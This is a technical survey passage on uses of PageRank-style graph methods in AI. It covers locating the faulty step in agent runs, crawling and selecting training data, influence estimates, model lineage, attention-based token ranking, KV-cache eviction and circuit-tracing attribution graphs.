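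### Turning an agent's run into a graph

AI agents fail in a similar way, with one bad step spoiling the steps that rely on it. The graph of a run has one node per step, whereas a tool catalogue has one per tool. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) links steps in two ways, using execution links to record which step came next and which agent took it, and dependency links to record what each step used.

Zhao's example is an agent that looks up a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the booking is wrong even though every step ran in the right order. Only a dependency link from the confirmation to the price would show that one relied on the other.

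Any log contains execution links, but logs rarely record what a step relied on. Zhao therefore grades dependency links by the evidence for them. A link is observed if the log shows two steps using the same file or database row, and declared if extra logging records what each step read and wrote. Otherwise, it is inferred from an assumption. The weakest assumption is that each step relied on every earlier step.

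That assumption makes the graph useless for ranking, because every five-step run gets the same scores regardless of what happened in it. If each step links to every earlier step and the last step's score is set to 1, PageRank gives 4.10, 2.22, 1.56, 1.21 and 1 from first to last. A simple chain has the same defect. It always ranks the first step highest, as in the chain of five papers that each cite the one before.

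*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple chain of steps, but its neural network also uses the text of each step, not just its position. Replacing the chain with dependencies inferred by a language model lowered accuracy at finding the faulty step by about 6 points on both coding and mathematics tasks, perhaps because many of the inferred links were wrong or too broad.

Even observed links have not yet been shown to be useful. Zhao used summaries of the dependency graph, such as its density and longest chain, to predict which runs would fail in six collections of agent runs. He then rewired the graphs at random without changing how many earlier steps each step depended on. The rewired graphs predicted failure about as well as the real ones. In one collection of coding runs, a failed run received a higher risk score than a successful one 80.4% of the time with the real links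 and 81.1% with the rewired ones. The rewiring could not change two of the four summaries, which limits the test. Predicting which runs fail is also a different task from finding the faulty step. But PageRank depends on where each link goes, and this experiment found no sign that the destinations carried useful information.

### Naming the step that caused the failure

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, made this task standard. A method gets the log of a failed run by a team of agents and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. *DeFA* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

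Current methods identify the right agent fairly often but are less accurate at finding the exact step. After training on similar runs, ASCon found the faulty step in 63% of cases on a benchmark called TracerTraj, compared with 33% for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On Who&When, without further training, ASCon found it in 20% of cases and DeepSeek in 22%. Giving DeepSeek ASCon's predictions raised its step accuracy to 43%, the best result in that comparison, and it identified the right agent in 67% of cases.

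A step's position in the run is a surprisingly strong clue to whether it is faulty. Zhao studied 126 failed runs from Who&When, averaging about nine steps each, and found that 57% of the faults were in the first third of the run. Choosing a step at random found the faulty one 12% of the time, and a simple model of position found it 16% of the time. A model that used the execution links, for instance to see how active each agent was, reached 21%. A more flexible curve fitted to position alone was better than that model at picking the single faulty step.

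Early mistakes can also be the hardest to spot. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that in runs by Magentic-One, a multi-agent system that often explores and changes its plans, accuracy was 8% for faults in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Two other systems showed no such pattern. According to *FALAT* (2026), language models often blame a later step that merely passed the error on. This is like blaming a front end for being slow when the cause is a slow database. Similarly, *GraphTracer* (2025) notes that when agents combine several sources, an error may only become visible when they write up the result.

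There seems to be no published test of PageRank for finding the faulty step in an agent's run. Existing methods instead use the graph to guide a language model. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), for example, a language model works backwards through the subtasks and compares each result with the expected one. It then examines the agents and steps behind any result that doesn't match.

The booking example suggests why PageRank alone would do badly at finding errors. Suppose the confirmation depends on the price and the reservation, and both of those depend on the customer's request. If the walk restarts at the confirmation, with α = 0.85 and the confirmation's score set to 1, the request scores 0.72 and the price and the reservation score 0.425 each. The request therefore ranks as the most likely source of the error, although nothing is wrong with it. The scores would be the same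 if the price had been correct and the booking had succeeded. The walk would need information about which steps look wrong, which eIRWR gets from anomaly scores. A fair test would then have to show that the walk does better than both ranking steps by position and running the same walk on a rewired graph.

### Rerunning from a changed step

A more direct method is to change a step and see what happens. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, has the agent carry out the later steps again, and checks whether the run now succeeds. With everything before step t held fixed, the effect of the change is

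P(success with a new step t) − P(success with the original step t).

In the booking example, supplying the current price and rerunning the rest should produce a correct booking, but holding the reservation again should not. The experiment therefore distinguishes two steps that PageRank scores equally. It also directly tests whether a step meets the definition of decisive, whereas a graph score can only be used to guess what a correction would do.

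Reruns take a lot of computation, though. If each new run is as long as the old one, changing step t in a run of T steps means carrying out T − t + 1 steps. Trying one change at every step then takes T(T + 1)/2 steps in total, which is 210 for a 20-step run and 1,275 for a 50-step run. Any step that sends an email or changes a database also needs a safe copy of the environment, restored before every attempt.

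One rerun may not be enough, because an agent can act differently each time. *PIVOT* (2026) warns that rerunning an agent unchanged tends to reproduce the same errors. Where that is true, a success after a change is good evidence that the change mattered. But if the original step leads to success in 30% of reruns and the corrected one in 60%, the difference measured from ten reruns of each has a standard error of about 21 points, so a 30-point improvement could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to 10 points takes about 45 reruns of each version. Testing one correction to the first step of a 20-step run would then take 1,800 steps.

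The result also depends on which correction is tried. Either a better price lookup or a last-minute price check before the confirmation would save the booking, so correcting more than one step can turn failure into success. One convention for such cases is to choose the earliest mistaken step. A run can also contain two independent mistakes, where fixing only one does not prevent the failure, much as the answer F needed both Y and Z. For these cases, *FALAT* looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough.

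A ranking that takes little compute could reduce the work of testing by indicating which steps to test first. In Zhao's study, the model based on execution links put the faulty step in its top three in 61% of runs, compared with 52% for the simple model based on position. In a nine-step run, trying one change at each of three steps means running at most 24 steps, compared with 45 for testing all nine. In the other 39% of runs, the search would have to continue past the top three.

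## Training examples and the data a model learns from

A language model learns from more text than anyone could read. Developers want to know which texts are worth collecting, and people who study a finished model want to know which texts shaped a particular answer. PageRank needs links, which a collection of documents doesn't have by itself. The links could come from the web, where the source pages already link to one another, or from software that links texts with similar content. They could also come from lineage, a record of which models and datasets were used to make others.

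### How links steer a web crawl

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied parts of the web since 2008 and gives the copies away. According to a Mozilla Foundation report cited in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), 64% of 47 language models had used filtered Common Crawl data. More than 80% of GPT-3's training text came from this filtered data.

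A typical monthly crawl captures about 3 billion pages, which link to more than 25 billion addresses, so the crawler has to choose. As Nagel (2023), in *Data Collection and Use Cases for NLP*, explains, Common Crawl used PageRank for this from 2008 to 2012. It then relied on lists of addresses donated by a search engine, and since 2017 it has used harmonic centrality. If d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x, the harmonic centrality of x is

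Σ_y 1/d(y, x),

where a node that cannot reach x adds nothing. A domain with 100 direct linkers and 1,000 others two links away scores 100 + 500 = 600.

Nagel considers this measure more robust against link spam than PageRank. Under PageRank, 150,000 fake packages could give a target 127,500 times the minimum score. Under the other measure, if 90 million domains can reach a well-known site in at most three links, that site scores at least 30 million. A spammer who points 150,000 fake domains at a target adds only 150,000 to its score, but a single link from the well-known site would raise the score to at least 22.5 million, because the target would then be within four links of those 90 million domains. Burns similarly advises website owners that one link from the core of the web could do more than dozens from isolated sites.

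A domain's rank determines how many of its pages the crawler may take. In 2022 the limit was 35 million addresses for the top domains and 1,000 for new domains or those ranked below 64 million. In a reply to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, Nagel confirmed that the approach was still the same, apart from minor changes to weights and thresholds.

Each page also has its own score. Nagel describes how the crawler adjusts it in a reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The crawler adds a little for every day since it last fetched the page, subtracts a little for every day since it last saw the address, and subtracts more if the page was missing last time. It skips pages below a threshold, then works down the list until it reaches the domain's limit.

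*Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017) describes a graph that includes every type of link, even those that only load a script or a font. Not all of these links are endorsements, so a company that hosts fonts could rank highly even if nobody had recommended its pages.

Burns reports that search consultants now track harmonic centrality, hoping to get their clients' sites into training data. The highest-ranked domains, such as Wikipedia and YouTube, are also among those that language models cite most. Burns thinks this is probably mainly because of their genuine authority, though overrepresentation in training data may contribute. However, according to Common Crawl's statistics page, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its crawls, because the crawler obeys sites' access rules and tries not to overload their servers.

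### Links against content in Craw4LLM

In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested whether links lead a crawler to useful training text. They simulated crawls on a snapshot of 900 million English web pages. Each crawler started from 10,000 random pages and repeatedly followed links from the 10,000 pages with the highest priority.

Yu and colleagues compared three web crawlers that differed in how they chose which pages to visit first. One prioritized pages by their number of incoming links, which closely tracks PageRank. Another chose pages at random. The third, Craw4LLM, used a text classifier's rating of how valuable each page would be for training. The researchers then trained a model with 411 million parameters on 20 million pages from each crawl and tested it on 23 tasks, where guessing would score 0.

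| Method | Pages crawled | Model score | Share of best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming links | 20 million | 0.156 | 69.5% |
| Random priorities | 20 million | 0.175 | 78.1% |
| Incoming links, keeping the best-rated half | 40 million | 0.187 | 83.3% |
| Random priorities, keeping the best-rated half | 40 million | 0.196 | 87.7% |
| Craw4LLM | 20 million | 0.213 | 95.3% |
| Sample of the best-rated tenth of all pages | 900 million | 0.224 | 100% |

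*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) reports that following the most-linked pages was worse than choosing pages at random, even when the crawler could discard half of what it found. The rank correlation between a page's incoming links and its rating was about −0.11.

The rating that Yu and colleagues call a page's "influence" on training measures how closely the page resembles a particular kind of text. They did not retrain a model without the page, so the rating does not measure the effect of removing it. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the classifier learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from two sources: OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and popular answers from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive. The correlation of −0.11 therefore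 shows only that heavily linked pages do not read like helpful answers. The model scores are better evidence because they come from training on the pages.

Yu and colleagues estimate that the link-based crawler would need 96 million pages to match Craw4LLM, which would mean Craw4LLM needs only 21% as many. But a crawler has to fetch a page before it can rate it, and counting every page Craw4LLM visited raises the figure to 48%. The higher figure probably better reflects the real saving for website owners.

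Links were still useful because highly rated pages tended to link to other highly rated pages, and Craw4LLM relies on this pattern to find them. Yu and colleagues did not try a personalised walk that restarted at highly rated pages, but it might exploit the same pattern, much as TrustRank does with trusted sites.

### The same question on Common Crawl's own pages

Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl, used its data to compare ways of ordering websites when the crawler can take only 10% of the available pages. Ordering them by harmonic centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as a random order, depending on the quality classifier. Ordering them with perfect knowledge of each site's quality would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. PageRank did about as well as harmonic centrality, and both did worse than random under the classifier that Craw4LLM used.

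He suggests that language is part of the explanation. That classifier rates non-English sites much higher than English ones, and a site's centrality also varies with its language. The classifier's ratings had a correlation with harmonic centrality of −0.083 across all sites but +0.064 among English ones. Language can't explain why the link-based crawler did worse than the random one in Yu and colleagues' simulation, because every page in that simulation was in English.

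Sampling a few pages from each site was a much better way to find high-quality pages than using the site's links. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that samples three pages per site and then takes more from the sites with the best samples. With a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as a crawler that treated all sites equally. Giving more of the budget to central sites made almost no difference. He did not train any models, so these results depend on the quality classifiers being accurate.

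Two other groups did train models, using links to choose among pages already collected. *DataComp-LM* (2024) divided its pages into fifths by the PageRank of their websites and trained models on each fifth. None of these models beat one trained on a random sample from all five.

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections from the same pool of data. The model trained on their "PageRank" selection, which actually used eigenvector centrality, scored 39.6% on 23 tasks, compared with 39.8% for the one trained on a random selection.

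An even mix of text from the most central and the most peripheral sites, as measured by betweenness, did better, scoring 41.4%. Five of the six mixes tested beat random selection, so the gain is probably not just luck from picking the best of six, although the best mix gained only 0.1 points on a smaller model. Peripheral sites helped most with factual knowledge.

The best mix took half its text from the bottom of the list, which is a reason to use links for variety rather than for ranking. A classifier that ignored links scored 42.3%, and combining it with the mix raised the score to 43.8%.

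### A hundred copies of one story

Similarity links don't need web addresses, so they can also connect conversations, exam questions or images. The usual method links each item to the items whose embeddings, or other numerical features, are closest to its own. A high score then means that an item is typical, but typical items are often the ones that can be removed from the training data with the least harm to the model.

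Suppose a training set has 1,000 texts, each of which links to the ten most similar ones. One hundred are near-copies of a single news story, another 100 are different articles about the same event, and the remaining 800 are on unrelated subjects and link only to one another.

The ten closest matches to any copy are other copies, so the copies link only to one another. The ten closest matches to a related article are copies too, because all 100 copies are about equally similar to it and they fill every place. Nothing links to the related articles. With α = 0.85, uniform restarts, and links spread evenly within each group, the scores are:

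| Texts | Number | Score of each | Likely effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 100 | 0.00185 | Almost none |
| Unrelated texts | 800 | 0.00100 | Its own content is lost |
| Related articles | 100 | 0.00015 | Its own content is lost |

Someone who kept the top 10% would get only 100 versions of one story. If any one of them were removed, the model could still learn the same facts from the other 99. Removing all 100 could matter a great deal, but the individual scores don't measure that.

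Like a closed group of fake packages, the copies can't raise their combined score just by linking to one another. Their links only retain the score that the related articles pass to the copies.

Deleting 99 of the copies fixes the ranking. If each related article then links to the remaining copy and to nine other related articles, the story scores about 0.0089 and the related articles about 0.0010 each. The story still ranks first but takes up only one place in the ranking. Developers usually remove near-duplicates before training, as Badoni and colleagues note, but the standard tools detect shared wording, so they could miss a hundred paraphrases of a story.

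### Selecting examples from a similarity graph

*Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (Chau, Ren and colleagues, 2026) ran PageRank on similarity graphs of two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Each collection had 60,000 images, and every image linked to its 15 nearest neighbours. The top-scoring images looked like standard examples of their class, while the lowest-scoring ones looked odd.

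Chau and colleagues then trained a classifier on only the top-scoring images. Trained on 1,000 digits, it labelled roughly 84% to 89% of the rest correctly, about as well as when they chose the images by k-medoids, an established method for finding representative examples. With 500 or more images of clothing, PageRank trailed k-medoids by at most 2 to 3 percentage points.

PageRank also chose a better balance of classes than k-medoids, but Chau and colleagues did not compare it with random choice, which tends to produce a good balance without any graph. PageRank may not have added much to simply adding up the weights of each image's incoming links, since its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with that total.

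Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Coreset Selection via K-Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, did include random choice. Their method, KNNG-CS, uses a single step of a walk. It divides one vote from each example among that example's ten nearest neighbours, giving closer ones larger shares, and scores each example by the total it receives. It then selects the highest-scoring example, deletes it along with all the examples that voted for it, and repeats.

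The deletions partly solve the problem of near-copies. In the news example, each copy gets votes from about ten other copies and ten related articles. Each selection therefore removes about eleven copies, so the method would choose at least ten copies before none were left, instead of choosing all 100. It would also discard the related articles, because it treats the chosen copies as already representing them.

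Liu and colleagues tested the method on four tables of records, including one of credit-card customers who might default. They trained a simple classifier on the 1% of each table that the method selected. Its accuracy was close to that of a classifier trained on all the data and clearly higher than that of one trained on a random 1%. They did not test the votes and the deletions separately, so the gain may come mainly from avoiding repetition.

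*Beyond Similarity* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a walk on a graph to choose examples for fine-tuning language models, which means training them further for a particular task. The graph links examples that would change the model in similar ways. The paper measures this with gradients, which are lists of numbers that show how an example's error changes as each model parameter changes.

G2IS selects training examples with a walk that starts at an example suited to the target task. At each step, it moves to the unused example most similar to the last one, as long as the new example doesn't conflict with any already chosen and keeps the selection close to the task. The walk never revisits an example or restarts, so it produces a list of examples rather than PageRank scores.

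In one test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 62.0% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly after training on the 1% of the data that G2IS chose. It answered 58.3% correctly after training on all the data and 60.7% after training on 1% chosen by LESS, which matches each example to the task separately. But Zhao and colleagues did not compare G2IS with a random 1%. Random selection might also have done fairly well, since a small sample can beat the full dataset. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) calls random selection "a common strong baseline."

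None of these experiments shows PageRank on a similarity graph choosing better training data for a language model than random choice would.

### Estimating what one example changed

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to train the model again without it. If L is the model's error on some test text, the influence of example z on that text is

L(after training without z) − L(after training with z).

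A positive value means that z helped. The value measures the effect of removing z, so near-copies in the training data hide one another's effects. Measuring it also takes an enormous amount of compute. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, wanted to trace answers to a pool of about 86,600 fine-tuning examples. Testing each example by retraining would have taken about 86,600 fine-tuning runs for each model, and even then the randomness of training could easily hide the effect of a single example.

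Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the change without retraining. Let g(z) be the gradient for the training example and g(test) the gradient for the test text. Let H be the table that describes how sharply the average training error curves as the parameters move. With n training examples, the estimated influence of z is

(1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

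The term g(z) is the pull of training example z on the parameters. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ shows how the parameters would move if that pull were removed. The movement is small if the other examples hold the parameters firmly in place. Multiplying the movement by g(test) gives its effect on the test text.

A model with one parameter illustrates how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the model learns the mean of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. The error for each number is half its squared distance from the model's value, so H is 1 and the pull of the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change the mean by −6/5 = −1.2. The true change is −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

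The effect of removing a group is harder to predict. Removing 4 alone doesn't change the mean, because 4 equals the mean. The formula therefore predicts that removing both 4 and 10 will change the mean by −1.2, the same change it predicts for removing 10 alone, but the true change is −2.

For a language model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so newer methods avoid working with all of it. DataInf approximates H, while LESS leaves it out and measures how similar the two gradients are. Schoenegger and Roth used both methods, and calculated gradients only for a small set of added parameters that fine-tuning adjusts.

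Researchers check such estimates by comparing their rankings with the results of retraining. Schoenegger and Roth cite several studies in which influence functions predicted retraining poorly for deep networks whose training had stopped before the error levelled off. One reason is that a retrained model can end up far from the original, but the formula assumes a small change. The estimates agree better with a modified test that penalises the retrained model for departing from the original's predictions. No single accuracy figure exists for today's largest models, because measuring it would require retraining them once per example, which these methods are meant to avoid.

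The estimates can also be low for important examples. A model that has learned a text well makes little error on it, so the gradient is small. In the extreme case of the 100 copies of the news story, the model would predict the story almost perfectly, so the estimate for each copy would be low.

The examples with the highest influence estimates don't necessarily make a useful set, either. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models and tried to explain 1,000 test outputs with up to 25 training examples each. They judged each set by how well a mixture of its gradients could reproduce the gradient of the output. By this measure, common rules such as taking the examples with the highest estimates often did worse than choosing at random. They cite earlier findings that the top examples are often redundant, or are outliers that rank highly for almost every output. Choosing influential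 examples that also represented the others worked better. They checked that their measure was related to the effect of one further training step on the chosen examples, but they didn't test the sets by retraining the models.

Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, found something similar when they used five scores to decide which examples to delete. Most did no better than random deletion without careful tuning. The exception measures how much an example's gradients vary during training. Using it, they deleted 45% of the data, and accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 85.0%.

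### A table of influences has nowhere to walk

Influence estimates form a table with a row for each training example and a column for each output. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* describes calculating LESS scores in this way, one for each pair of a training example and a target example. This small table has invented numbers:

| Training example | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
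| A | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |

To turn the table into a graph, one can link each output to the examples that influenced it. A walk from output 1 then goes to A with probability 2/3 and to B and C with probability 1/6 each. The walk ends there because the examples have no outgoing links. If output 1's score is set to 1 and α is 0.85, the scores are 0.567 for A and 0.142 each for B and C, which is just the first column rescaled. For output 2, one would also have to drop B's negative entry or count it as if B had helped.

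PageRank can add something new only if the training examples link to one another. To create those links, one could treat every example as an output too, and estimate how much each example improves the model's performance on every other. For 86,600 examples, that would take about 7.5 billion estimates, which a random walk could use to move from example to example.

But adding up the paths in that table would count some effects twice. If A helps the model learn B, and B helps it learn C, the influence estimate for A on C already includes what A contributes through B, because removing A from training removes that contribution too. Summing paths gives an exact total when each link records only a direct effect. Influence estimates already include indirect effects, so they don't need a walk to add them.

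Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem because their links record how similar two examples' effects on the model would be, not whether one example affects or depends on the other. This similarity is useful for choosing a varied or consistent set of examples.

### When models train other models

The lineage of models and datasets is a more natural dependency graph. A developer may start from an existing model, train it on text that another model wrote, and use a third model to filter the data. If every model and dataset links to whatever went into it, the result is a directed acyclic graph, since nothing can be trained on something that doesn't exist yet.

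Craw4LLM's final model has a short lineage of this kind. The model depends on a set of 20 million pages. That set depends on the snapshot of the web and on the classifier. The classifier depends on OpenHermes 2.5, the Reddit answers and a sample of ordinary web pages. If a walk restarts at the model, with α = 0.85 and the model's score set to 1, the scores are:

| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Selected pages | 0.850 |
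| Web snapshot | 0.361 |
| Classifier | 0.361 |
| OpenHermes, Reddit answers, ordinary web pages | 0.102 each |

The snapshot and the classifier have the same PageRank, but they are not equally important. Without the snapshot, there would have been nothing to train on. Yu and colleagues' experiment shows roughly what happens without the classifier. The random crawler found the same number of pages without using any ratings, and the model trained on them scored 0.175 instead of 0.213.

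The links in this graph also represent different kinds of dependence. The model learned from the text of the selected pages, but OpenHermes affected the model only by influencing which pages the crawler selected. PageRank's random walk treats both kinds the same way.

Weighting links by the amount of data would not solve the problem. Suppose a developer trains a model on 95% web text and 5% answers written by a stronger model. With equal links, each source gets 0.425. With links weighted by amount, the web text gets 0.808 and the answers get 0.043. But the developer would have to train the model without the answers to find out whether it learned to follow instructions from them or learned nothing beyond what it had learned from the web text.

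A lineage score could still help show how far a problem might have spread. If someone discovers that a widely used dataset contains poisoned or stolen text, the graph shows which models to check, and a high score means many models descend from that dataset. The score does not measure how much of the bad text survived later filtering and training. Older models and datasets would tend to score highest, since every link points to something older. The score would also miss any source that a developer did not disclose.

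It is unclear whether anyone has published PageRank scores for a graph of models and datasets. Checking such scores against the measured effects of removal would be harder than for any single training set, because removing one early model would mean recreating every dataset it helped generate, then retraining every later model that used those datasets.

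## Tokens and features inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. A step called attention moves information between tokens, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how much each token takes from each other token. These numbers form a transition matrix, so nobody has to build the network separately.

### Attention as a random walk

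For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The attention weight from token i to token j is

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where q_i · k_j measures how well i's query matches j's key, and d is the length of those lists. Dividing by the total makes each row sum to 1. Token i then receives a mixture of the tokens' values in these proportions. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and every head has its own table.

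*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) treats one head's table as a random walk and calls its stationary distribution TokenRank. The usual alternative is to add up each column to get the total attention each token receives. In the paper's five-token example, several tokens attend to token 0, so it has the highest total. But token 0 attends mainly to token 3, which attends mainly to token 4, and TokenRank ranks token 4 first.

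An attention table can contain closed groups or repeating cycles, so Erel and colleagues add PageRank's uniform restarts to guarantee a single answer. Restarts matter even more in a typical language model, where a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Here is a small example:

| From | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
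| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Token 1 can attend only to itself, so without restarts a walk that reaches it never leaves, and it ends up with the whole score. With α = 0.85 and uniform restarts, the scores for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.788, 0.126 and 0.087. Token 1 also receives the most direct attention, but only 57% of the total. Citation networks have the same age bias because their links also point to earlier items.

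Erel and colleagues avoided this problem by testing TokenRank on image models, whose tokens are mostly patches of a picture that can attend to one another in both directions. In their most relevant test, which resembles a removal experiment, they hid the highest-ranked tokens from the first half of the layers, a few more at a time, and tracked how well the model still classified 5,000 images. The table shows the average remaining accuracy as a share of the original. A lower number means the hidden tokens mattered more.

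| How the tokens were ranked | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| From the central patch alone | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank did best in all four model families, but it beat the best simpler rule by more than 0.01 only in DINOv2. The test also left out the easiest case, the special token that these models use to summarise the image. TokenRank nearly always puts this token first. Hiding it lowered accuracy so much that the other tokens could not be compared.

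The other tests also gave mixed results. Erel and colleagues replaced total attention with TokenRank in a method that guides an image generator. A standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, improved from 52.5 to 50.1, but the generator scored 45.8 without guidance. In a test of outlining objects in pictures, a related walk scored 87.2 after one step, 94.3 after two and 89.8 after three. Erel and colleagues explain that longer walks of this kind drift to hubs, which are usually in the background. Walks on document graphs also drift to hubs.

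### Choosing which tokens to remember

As a language model writes, it stores the key and value of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a computer's memory, so engineers look for tokens whose keys and values the model doesn't need.

Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, choose those tokens with personalised PageRank. Their method, PRKV, needs no extra training. When it compresses a long prompt, it works as follows:

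1. It takes the most recent tokens (64 in the tests below) and one "landmark" from each block of 64 earlier tokens. The landmark is the token whose key differs most from the average.
2. It computes the attention weights among these tokens and uses them as the transition matrix.
3. It runs three rounds of PageRank with α = 0.85. The most recent tokens get twice the restart weight of the others.
4. It adds a small constant to each token's PageRank and multiplies the result by the size of the token's value.
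5. It keeps the tokens with the highest scores. It also always keeps four "sink" tokens, normally the first in the text, which attract attention almost regardless of what they contain.

A second version, PRKV-GLB, covers every token in memory. It links two tokens more strongly if the same recent tokens attend to both.

Kim and Park tested both versions on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long prompts. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average score on 16 tasks after each rule deleted 50%, 75% or 90% of the stored tokens. With nothing deleted, the model scored 47.3. SnapKV keeps the tokens that recent tokens attend to most, and Expected Attention predicts which tokens later ones will attend to.

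| Rule | 50% deleted | 75% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 45.1 | 41.9 | 35.1 |
| Expected Attention | 48.5 | 45.4 | 37.2 |
| Size of value only | 48.5 | 44.7 | 35.2 |
| PageRank only, PRKV | 41.2 | 37.4 | 32.9 |
| PageRank only, PRKV-GLB | 45.0 | 41.9 | 35.9 |
| PRKV | 48.9 | 46.3 | 37.6 |
| PRKV-GLB | 48.8 | 45.8 | 39.1 |

When half the tokens are deleted, performance comes almost entirely from the size of the value. Adding PageRank raises the score by at most 0.4 points, and PageRank alone scores below every other rule in the table or about the same as the worst of them. PageRank helps more as memory gets tighter, adding 2.4 points in PRKV and 3.9 in PRKV-GLB when 90% of the tokens are deleted.

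How the two graphs are built probably explains much of this. On a prompt of 10,000 tokens, PRKV's walk covers only 64 recent tokens and 156 landmarks. The published equations give the other 9,780 tokens no PageRank, so the method would have to select among them by the size of the value. If it keeps 5,000 tokens, only a small fraction of them can have been selected by the walk.

PRKV-GLB's links have no direction, so without restarts its walk would rank tokens by the total weight of their links, which here equals the total attention each token receives from the recent window. SnapKV ranks tokens by roughly that total, and the two rules score almost the same until 90% of the tokens are removed. Restarts make some difference, but most of this version's PageRank score seems to come from direct attention.

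PRKV's lead also depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it beat every rival with 50%, 75% and 90% of tokens deleted. On Gemma-3-12B with 90% deleted, TOVA, a simple rule that drops tokens that receive little attention, scored 38.4, compared with 37.6 for PRKV-GLB and 35.8 for PRKV. The largest gain over Expected Attention on a reasoning test came on 500 mathematics problems, where the model had to delete tokens while writing its solution. With memory for an eighth of the maximum length, the model solved 52.4% of the problems using PRKV-GLB and 46.0% using Expected Attention.

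Under several rules for deleting tokens, the model scored higher with half the tokens deleted than with all of them. Some of the deleted tokens must have been lowering the score, which attention weights can't show because they are never negative.

### What attention weights leave out

An attention weight gives the proportion of a token's value that another token receives, but the value itself may be large or small. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of size 1 contributes 0.6. Another with a weight of 0.1 and a value of size 10 contributes 1.0, although the walk is six times less likely to go there. Kim and Park multiply by the size of the value for this reason. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines TokenRank with the sizes of the values. Even a large contribution can have little effect, since another may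 point in the opposite direction and cancel it.

A second step of the walk also has no exact counterpart in the model, because the model uses each head's table only once. The heads in the next layer compute new tables from the updated tokens. Some earlier studies multiply the tables of successive layers, which follows the model's order of computation more closely than walking repeatedly on one table.

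Attention is also only part of each layer. Most of the rest is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. An attention table doesn't show what the MLPs do with the information that attention moves between tokens.

### Features and a simplified copy of the model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes attribution graphs, which include the MLPs. Each graph shows how a model arrived at one output. The graphs use features as nodes rather than single neurons, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A feature is inactive most of the time, and when it is active it often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital" or basketball.

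Ameisen and colleagues got features by training a cross-layer transcoder as a substitute for the MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. With 10 million features, the substitute matched the most likely next token of an 18-layer research model on only half of the test prompts.

They therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as fixed "error" nodes, and freeze both the attention weights and the factors that each layer uses to rescale its inputs at their values in the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may respond differently once someone changes a feature.

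Freezing these parts makes the connection between any two features linear. The strength of a link is

strength = activation of the source × weight of the connection,

so a source with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 adds 0.6 to its target. The links into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that input is high enough. The strengths are exact for the corrected copy but only estimates for the real model.

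In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with the letters DAG. In the graph, features for "Digital" strengthen features that produce a D in the right place, and those strengthen a feature for producing the whole of DAG. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so this summary leaves out most of the graph.

### Finding the nodes that matter

Ameisen and colleagues use a sum over paths to decide which nodes to keep:

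1. Replace every link's strength with its absolute value.
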